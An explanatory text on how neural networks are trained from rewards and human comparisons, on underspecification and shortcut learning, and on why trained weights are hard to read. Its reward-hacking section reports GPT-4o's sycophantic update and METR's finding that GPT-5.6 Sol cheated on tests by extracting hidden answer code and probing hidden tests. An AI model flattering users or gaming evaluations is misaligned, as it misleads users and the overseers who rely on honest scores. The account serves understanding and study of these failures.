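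This kind of training produces a network that continues text plausibly, which is not quite what most users want. On the web, a question is often followed by more questions, as in an exam paper or a list of FAQs, so a network trained only on raw text may respond to a question by adding more. Developers need a further training signal to make it answer instead.

### A reward for success

Sometimes developers can score an attempt without knowing how to make a good one. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company that later released ChatGPT gives a formula that its researchers wrote to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip:

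$$R = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed at which the body rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $v$ measures how hard the joints are working, and $s$ is the speed at which the body moves backwards. With $b = 5$, $h = 1.5$, $v = 2$ and $s = 1$, the reward is 8.5. If the body were a metre lower, with everything else unchanged, the reward would be 7. The reward is therefore highest when the robot spins backwards quickly while high off the ground.

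In training, the robot makes many attempts with some randomness in its movements, and the computer scores each attempt by adding up its rewards. The resulting network takes the positions and speeds of the robot's parts as input and outputs a force for each joint. The researchers did not specify these forces, either in the formula or separately.

Writing the formula took two hours. It worked, but the researchers found the resulting backflip much less elegant than one they got by another method. The formula also has no term for landing upright, which most people would consider part of a backflip. Someone who has seen a few backflips could judge the robot's attempts at a glance, and the other method uses that ability.

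### Choosing the better of two attempts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second neural network to produce the reward. People watched pairs of short clips of a robot and chose the better clip in each pair. The second network, usually called a *reward model*, learned to give higher scores to the kind of clip people chose. The robot then trained on those scores instead of a hand-written formula.

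A person's choice contains no numbers, so the method needs a way to get from choices to scores. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives clip A a total score of $r_A$ and clip B a total score of $r_B$, the *Bradley–Terry model* predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_B - r_A)}.$$

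With $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$, the exponential is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the probability that the person chooses A is 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, which had a probability of 0.27, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31.

| $r_A - r_B$ | Probability that A is preferred | Loss if the person chooses A | Loss if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
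| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

Training then works as it did for the tripling rule. If the person chooses A in the worked example, the slope of the loss is −0.27 with respect to $r_A$ and +0.27 with respect to $r_B$, so gradient descent adjusts the reward model's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. Clips that resemble A will generally score higher too, including clips nobody has judged.

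The formula is the Elo formula for chess players on a different scale, with the two clips as the players and the person deciding which one wins. A difference of one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. As with Elo ratings, only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so the researchers had to fix the average reward separately.

The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one mistaken click on an obvious pair could produce a loss of 10 (last row of the table), enough to distort the scores. With it, the predicted probability of either choice never falls below 0.05, which limits the loss from a single mistake to about 3.

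### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, three processes ran at the same time. The robot practised and trained on the current reward model's scores. The system sent pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, to a person, who could choose one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The system also kept training the reward model on the growing collection of answers. The reward model was actually three models whose scores the system averaged, and it gave priority to pairs of clips on which the three disagreed. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random, though it seems a sensible way to save people's time.

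A simulated robot learned to do backflips, land upright and start again from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile, the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, some 1,300 comparisons taught a system to stay level with the other cars. That goal came from the people giving feedback, since the game's own score rewards overtaking.

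The researchers gave the feedback for these three behaviours and could judge the results only by watching. For a stricter test, they took tasks that already had a reward formula, hid the formula from the system and used it only to measure success. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, although the researchers ran the human version only once per task. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The system never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because one- or two-second clips of that game are hard to judge. On Enduro it did better than the same training method using the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which the score didn't count.

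Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring each one, for example out of ten. On the robot tasks, reward models that learned from comparisons also did much better than ones that learned from scores, even when the scores were exact. A typical comparison took contractors only three to five seconds.

The method moved from robots to text within a few years. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared summaries of online posts, and a network with 1.3 billion weights trained on their choices. Human judges preferred its summaries to those of a network with 12 billion weights that had only imitated human-written examples. They also preferred its summaries to the posters' own. Some of this advantage came from length, since the judges tended to like longer summaries.

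### How much a reward can teach

OpenAI says it trained the backflip with 900 bits of feedback. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. In plain text, 900 bits can store about 113 letters, which is hardly enough to define a backflip, let alone describe how each joint should move.

Turing had pointed out this limit for a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments. The robot got around it by learning mostly from the simulator, which supplied 70 hours of experience of what happens when a joint pushes in a certain way. People's comparisons only had to pick out one kind of movement from those the robot could find by practice.

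A right-or-wrong reward provides less information when success is rare, because it carries a full bit only if both results are equally likely. If a language model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the reward for each attempt provides about 0.08 bits on average. An attempt may also be thousands of tokens long, and the reward does not indicate which of them were responsible for the result. Samuel had the same difficulty with his checkers program. Raw text provides far more information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, although the real figure is much lower because most text is partly predictable.

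Turing's remedy was to give the pupil other, "unemotional" channels of communication. He imagined using rewards to teach a machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, after which the teacher could give it orders and would need far fewer punishments. Developers of language models do something similar, but the network first learns language from raw text, without any rewards. A short instruction such as "answer in French" can then convey what would otherwise take many rewarded attempts to teach.

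### How language models combine these signals

After next-word training, a language model is usually trained on labelled examples, as Qwen2.5-Max was. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, which teaches the network to answer questions instead of adding more questions. Then people choose between two answers to the same request, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores, as the robot did. In *The Story of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolfe counts this step among the biggest factors in the recent boom in generative AI.

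Human judges are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree on what makes a good answer. Some developers therefore write principles in ordinary sentences, for example that an answer should admit uncertainty or should not help anyone build a weapon. A language model then chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choice replaces a person's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its list of principles a constitution. Anyone can read such principles, but they are not an exact specification, because whether an answer "admits uncertainty" depends on how the judging model applies those words.

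For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a judge. A short program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In one common scheme, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above average, so training makes its tokens more likely, while each wrong one is 0.25 below average, so its tokens become less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

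A developer may use all these signals for a single model, and even for a single request. When a user asks for a program with an explanation, tests can score the program and a reward model can score the explanation. The developer then has to choose how much weight to give each score.

### Where the precision goes

All four methods let developers leave the desired behaviour undefined, but each still needs exact definitions elsewhere. Gradient descent needs a slope calculated from a formula, and no one can calculate the slope of "a good backflip". Training can use the idea only after someone has turned it into a number that can be calculated exactly every time.

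| Signal | What people can leave undefined | What has to be exact |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | What makes two faces alike | Every label, and the loss formula |
| Next word | Grammar, facts and style | The text itself, token by token, and the loss formula |
| Reward for success | How to move the joints or solve the equation | The reward formula, the stored answer or the tests |
| Comparisons | What a good backflip or summary is | Every recorded choice, the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model that results |

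A conventional programmer states exactly what the computer should do, while someone training a network states exactly how to score its output and on which examples, and leaves the rest to the training procedure. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data serve as a proxy for what people want from a model's answers, because nobody can write a clearly defined loss function for it.

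A proxy for a goal can be exact and still be wrong. A reward model meant to score a robot's backflips can give a clip the same high score every time, to ten decimal places, even though the clip shows the robot falling on its head. A system trained on that score learns to raise it, but whether its backflips also improve depends on how well the score matches what people wanted.

### What can be specified and what can be verified

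In November 2025 Karpathy, whose 2017 essay had compared training to programming, proposed a rule for which tasks would suit training best. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes the rule as "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify" and "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify". By "specify" he evidently means setting out the steps, so a checkable specification, like the one for sorting a list, would fall under "verify".

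In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy again treats training as a search for a program, much as Turing had described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Karpathy adds that the search works well only if it is possible to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically.

Coding meets all three conditions. In a later remark on Willison's blog, Karpathy names explicit, verifiable rewards as one reason why models have made dramatic progress at restructuring large programs and finding security flaws. For other tasks, according to a longer version of his 2025 post carried by the news feed MarketNews, developers have to rely on imitation, which he considers weaker, or hope that skills will carry over from tasks they can check. He expects progress to be slower on creative and strategic work and on tasks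 that need common sense. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach repeats his example of a model that is excellent at code and mathematics but recommends walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. One such mistake is weak evidence, since developers can easily fix a famous example.

A simulator allows as many attempts at a backflip as needed, but no program could recognise a good one until Christiano and colleagues trained one from human comparisons. Such comparisons can therefore provide an approximate automatic check for a task that had none. They can do the same for summaries and, to some extent, for polite conversation. Whether a task counts as verifiable depends partly on how much effort people have put into building a check for it.

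Some of Autor's examples of expert judgement fail on the other two conditions. A doctor who chooses a cancer treatment may find out years later whether it worked, so a reward exists in principle. But nobody can return the patient to their original condition and try another drug, let alone repeat this thousands of times. Learning to land a plane in dangerous conditions by trial and error would be just as hopeless without flight simulators. In a good simulator, a system can crash as often as it needs to, and what it learns is as reliable as the simulator.

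Fluent writing fits Karpathy's rule less well. No automatic check exists for whether a paragraph is well written, yet language models wrote fluently before automatically checked rewards became common. They learned this mostly by predicting the next word, which is imitation on an enormous scale. The computer can check each prediction against the actual word, but this only tests agreement with the text, and a paragraph can match the style of many others and still be false. Karpathy wrote "easily", so the rule makes more sense as a claim about where progress will be fastest than as a limit on what training can do.

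O'Reilly raises a more practical objection, that people often use AI where checking is difficult. The software developer Tim Bray read a biography of himself on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. It contained some big errors and many subtle ones that only Bray would have noticed, and some of the sources it cited did not support the text at all. Every fact in a biography is either true or false, so in one sense the task is completely verifiable. An automatic check could catch a citation that doesn't support its sentence, but checking many of the smaller facts would require asking Bray.

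## What an inexact goal leaves undecided

Very different weights can produce the same training score, so even an exact score may not determine how a system will behave outside training. In the tripling example, the formula $y = w \cdot x + b$ fits the single training example whenever $2w + b = 6$. The starting point determines which pair of $w$ and $b$ gradient descent reaches, and with a step size of 0.1 it gets there in one update.

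| Starting $w$ and $b$ | Final $w$ and $b$ | Output for 2 | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2.6 and 0.8 | 6 | 26.8 |
| 0 and 0 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 6 | 25.2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.4 and 5.2 | 6 | 9.2 |

All four rules fit the example perfectly, but none of them triples 10, so a second example, that 10 should give 30, would rule them all out. But a large network can have far more weights than examples, and its developers cannot list the rules that would fit equally well. They usually check it on a *test set*, examples kept out of training. These normally come from the same source as the training examples, so two rules that agree on one set will tend to agree on the other.

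### Cues that happen to accompany the answer

In *shortcut learning*, a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a kind of network that other groups had reported could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected patients came from scientific papers and websites, while those of uninfected patients all came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the marker showing the left or right side of the body, therefore predicted the illness. When the researchers swapped markers between images, the predictions shifted accordingly. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

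Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested for shortcuts without having to guess the cue. They used 93,203 chest X-rays and trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Some networks received whole images, and others received images with a black rectangle over the lungs and everything close to them. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

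Networks trained and tested on images with the lungs covered still reached at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple statistical model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. Networks trained on whole images also did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs showing, when their results for pneumonia and fluid were close to guessing or worse.

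Some of this may have a medical explanation. Fluid can be visible outside the outline of the lungs, and cutting along that outline may disturb useful detail at the edge. The pneumonia result is harder to explain this way, because the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image. But the experiment does not show which cue the network used. When Sourget and colleagues repeated it with the same type of network on eye photographs, the results were closer to what a doctor would hope for. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, and the AUC for the disease was 0.78 when only the disc was visible and 0.58 when it was hidden.

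The strength of a shortcut depends on how closely the cue and the answer coincide in training. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) varied this overlap using images from two scanners of the same model. When illness was equally common on both scanners in the training data, the networks diagnosed arterial disease about equally well on either. When all the ill patients had been scanned on one device and all the healthy ones on the other, the diagnosis depended entirely on the scanner. The researchers had already corrected the visible differences between the images, but a network could still tell the scanners apart perfectly.

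### Equal on the test, different in use

Networks with the same training data and the same test results can still behave differently in use. A misleading cue in the data is unlikely to explain these differences, because it should affect every network trained on it in much the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on the test set.

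They begin with an epidemic model that has only two adjustable numbers, the rate of transmission $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day, so early case counts reveal only that difference. Values of 0.3 and 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do values of 0.7 and 2 days. By the standard formula for the peak,

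$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once, and the second predicts 5%. Both fit the early data equally well. Anyone can see the problem in this model because its two numbers have meanings, and a doctor could settle it by finding out how long patients stay infectious.

For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues had to find the differences by experiment. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs with the same code. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, heavily distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

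| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would handle distortion best. Two copies disagreed on an average of 16% of ordinary photographs, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, showed the same pattern. Their accuracy varied by about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

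The same study trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation between their judgements and people's ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So the same procedure produced some models that relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, although they all scored nearly the same on the ordinary test.

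The medical results were less uniform. Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Ten networks for skin conditions varied by skin type, but for most types the variation could have been chance, and the researchers called this part exploratory. They conclude from the study as a whole that if some of the equally accurate networks behave well, developers may be able to select for good behaviour without giving up accuracy.

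These networks are now old, but a recent study found the same effect in a speech-recognition model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) further trained the released model Granite-Speech-2B on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, starting from the same weights but using a different seed each time. On other audiobook recordings, the share of words that the six versions got wrong differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, it differed by 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on audiobooks did worst.

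The seed also affected whose speech was transcribed poorly. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between versions. The researchers suspect that the order of the training examples caused most of the differences, since much of the variation remained when they switched off the other main source of randomness. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had a much smaller effect. The study covers only one family of models and small-scale further training, so its figures may not apply to a large model trained from scratch.

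*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that in medical imaging, if two copies of one model can differ significantly because of the seed, a similar difference between two models is weak evidence that one method is better. Exactly repeatable training, such as Amazon reported for Ergo, doesn't solve this, because producing the same network every time gives no reason to prefer it to the networks other seeds would have produced.

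A finished model can also settle an open question without alerting the user to it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested code-writing models on task descriptions that lacked necessary details, collecting ten programs for each description. On one set of short Python tasks, all ten programs behaved alike for 50% to 73% of the incomplete descriptions, depending on the model. In those cases, a user who compared the ten programs would have seen no disagreement to suggest that the description had more than one reading.

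### Earning the score without doing the task

If a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, researchers say it is *gaming* the score, or call the behaviour reward hacking.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

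OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used recent data and its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

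As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the score from users' clicks is 0.4 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If clicks count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking changes when the weight on clicks passes 37.5%, even though the individual scores stay the same.

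The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Neither result is surprising, since no test before release specifically measured flattery, and people who enjoy a flattering answer may well rate it highly. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' responses were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

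Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is also only a proxy for good answers, though it is probably harder to raise with flattery. The explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

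A system can also game a test that people use to measure it. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates the *time horizon* of AI systems on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test software or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. The model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and on another it used its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

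| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it could not have done the tasks honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

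METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thought the model was not far more capable than its competitors, but based this on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend. METR also warned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on the weights alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a test's scorer worked.

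### Finding a wrong rule

Conventional programs also do what their programmers wrote, even when the programmers meant something else. The faults that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited in METR's test software are examples. A smaller example is a program that wrongly decides whether a year is a leap year.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The line treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4. This gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so someone could test all 199 years without finding a mistake. But century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the program will be wrong about 2100. A learned shortcut can likewise agree with the correct rule on every test.

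A reader who knows the calendar can see from the code that the exception is missing, without trying 2100, and can add it. Suppose a network learned from the same 199 years and got them all right. No single weight would show that the exception was missing, and training with another random seed might produce a network that gives a different answer for 2100. The practical way to find the mistake would be to enter 2100 or a similar year, but someone would first have to think of trying it.

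Reading a program's code does not guarantee finding its faults. A large program may contain millions of lines, and some faults arise only from how distant parts interact. Programmers often discover these from a failure, as the developers of a network do, but they can then trace the wrong result back to the instructions that produced it and see why those instructions are wrong.

Researchers can sometimes find a wrong learned rule by looking inside the model. A team studying pneumonia found one because its model was a list of readable rules. For the COVID-19 networks, DeGrave and colleagues used a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. It often highlighted the side markers, but it also highlighted the lungs, so the researchers had to confirm that the markers mattered by swapping them and checking that the predictions changed.

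People may be able to spot a mistake in the hand-written reward or training code by reading it. OpenAI's staff could read that the GPT-4o update added a reward for thumbs-up clicks. But flattery wasn't written into the reward, and the testers who noticed something was off did so by talking to the model.

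## Why trained weights are hard to read

The developer of a neural network can inspect everything in it. The file contains every weight, the training code is ordinary readable software, and for any input the developer can print each multiplication in the order the computer performs it. But the developer lacks the help that programmers normally leave for one another, as in these lines from an online shop's software.

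```python
# Free delivery over £50. Finance asked for this limit in March.
def delivery_charge(order_total):
    return 0 if order_total > 50 else 4.99
```

The function and its input have names, and the comment records who wanted the rule. The rule is also in one place, so a programmer can raise the limit by changing the 50, without changing the rest of the program.

A network trained on the shop's past orders could learn to charge much the same amounts. One of its units might turn on at £50 because it has a weight of 0.2 and a bias of −10, and 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 0. The file would not contain the number 50 or any mention of delivery or the finance department. The unit may well affect other outputs too, and if it does, nobody can safely change it to raise the limit.

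The Python function would give the same answers if somebody deleted the comment and renamed everything *a*, *b* and *c*. Programmers add names and comments for people who read the code later. Training only lowers the loss, and names and comments do nothing to lower it.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and the nature of the model

People call software opaque for several unrelated reasons. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, distinguished three of them in 2016, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes her scheme in full. A company or government may keep a system secret to protect itself, and possibly to deceive. The people who want to understand a system may be unable to read code, which is a specialist skill. Or the learned model itself may be hard to understand, because training adjusts a huge number of quantities together and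 the result doesn't match the way people reason.

According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell distinguished forms of opacity because each calls for a different remedy. If a bank refuses to reveal how it scores loan applications, a court can order it to. If the applicant can't follow the documents, she can hire an expert who can. But if the bank uses a large neural network, the expert may receive the complete file and still be unable to tell her why the bank turned her down. Amazon has published all of Ergo's weights, but even engineers with twenty years' experience could not look up what the 400-billionth one is for.

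The distinction between opacity due to a lack of expertise and opacity due to the nature of the model is not always clear. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that some people could understand a system in principle but cannot realistically examine all of it, because it has too many connections and weights. Teaching them more would not help much.

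### What a skilled person can fail to know

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves out secrecy and lack of expertise and considers only people who are competent and have full access. She distinguishes three things they might know about a piece of software:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
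- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A scientist may know which integral her program should calculate but not realise that a ready-made Python function treats her type of data differently from what she expects. The program returns a number and no error message. In another of Creel's examples, the algorithm and the code can both be right and the result still wrong because cosmic rays have flipped bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope. Only knowledge of that particular run would reveal the problem.

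Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply her terms to a written program and an imaginary network. The program was used to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. No human could check the whole proof by hand, but the mathematicians knew how the program checked each case because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster. The imaginary network has learned from examples to judge such cases and has never been wrong in tests.

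| What one might know | Appel and Haken's program | A network trained to judge the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Known, because the mathematicians devised it | Known for training, but not for the rule that training produced |
| How the code carries it out | Each part of the code performs a step of the method | The layers and the arithmetic are known, but not what each unit contributes to the answer |
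| A particular run | A log can record which case the program has reached and which step it is on | A log can record the case and every unit's output, but not what the network is checking |

The middle row of the table is disputed. Creel allows that with a small network, a person who has the weights and the input can trace every unit's response, and in that sense knows how the code works. Duede and Davey answer that nobody can see how code carries out an algorithm without knowing the algorithm, so they consider both opaque in a trained network. All three agree that the learned rule, the most important entry in the table, is missing.

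Even a patient person would be unlikely to recover the rule by following the arithmetic. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel objects that this could take longer than a lifetime. At one multiplication per second, a person would need some 1,700 years to work out a single token of Ergo's output, and would still have no explanation of why Ergo produced that token. Creel adds that following one input through a program reveals only the path for that input, which isn't enough to understand how the program would treat inputs that nobody has tried.

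### Features that no single unit represents

The weights would be much easier to interpret if each unit stood for one recognisable feature. Some units do, such as the nationality unit in the family-tree network and the units that respond to curves in image-recognition networks. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem rare in large language models.

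One reason is that a network can spread a feature over several units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) illustrates this with two features and two units. If the features are "this text is in French" and "this text is a question", the obvious arrangement gives each its own unit. After a 45° rotation, French adds 0.71 to both units, while a question subtracts 0.71 from unit 1 and adds 0.71 to unit 2.

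| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| English question | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| French question | 0 | 1.41 |

Unit 2 now responds to both features. Unit 1 gives the same output for a French question as for an English statement, so a developer who watched only unit 1 would conclude that it can't tell them apart. Together, the two outputs still contain all the original information. Multiplying each by 0.71 and adding the results gives 1 for both French texts and 0 for both English ones (apart from rounding). The next layer calculates weighted sums anyway, so it can use the rotated version as easily as the original, but a person reading the units one by one has to know the right combination first.

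This happens most freely in parts of a network where no fixed curve acts on the individual numbers. A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*. Elhage and colleagues point out that a developer could mix the numbers in all these lists in any reversible way, then undo the mixing in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically even though every number in the lists had changed. So there's no reason to expect the seventh number in an embedding to mean anything on its own. Where a curve does act on each unit separately, mixing the units would change the results, and features have some tendency to line up with units, though not reliably.

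A single unit can respond to things with no obvious connection, and researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that may respond to city names, date formats, fragments of computer code and people's names, depending on the context. When it activates, an observer can't tell from that unit alone whether the text contains a city or a date. Switching it off to make the model forget cities may also make the model worse at handling dates.

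### Three features in two dimensions

If a layer has to represent more features than it has units, no rotation can give each feature its own unit, so rotation can't be the whole explanation. The *superposition hypothesis* is that layers do represent more features than they have units, by letting the features' directions overlap.

Suppose that a layer has two units and that the loss would fall if it kept track of three features, A, B and C. It could use one unit for A and one for B and ignore C. Or it could place all three in the plane as arrows of length 1, at 120° to each other:

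$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The layer's output is the sum of the arrows for whichever features are present. To read A from it, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up, as for the strength of a concept in AlphaZero. For A and B this gives

$$A \cdot B = 1 \times \left(-\tfrac12\right) + 0 \times \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} = -\tfrac12,$$

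so whenever B is present it takes half a point off the reading for A. C does the same.

| Features present | Layer's output | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only B is present, the reading for A is −0.5, but it should be 0. The network can easily correct this by applying the curve that replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings are then exactly right in the rows with a single feature. When A and B are both present, each has a reading of 0.5, so it is still clear which features are present, but they appear to be at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the output is the same as when none are. Shi and colleagues note that no method of reading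 can distinguish those two cases.

The overlapping arrangement gives a wrong reading only when two or more of the features occur together, so its value depends on how often that happens. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will be present in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. A layer that ignored C would be wrong about C in 100 out of 10,000. If each feature occurred in half of all inputs, the two arrangements would be wrong equally often. Most features of text are rare. For example, very few passages mention Lisbon, and hardly any of those also contain a chess opening.

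Wide layers have far more room. Shi and colleagues quote a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions (ignoring the sign):

$$\text{largest overlap} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m\,(n-1)}}$$

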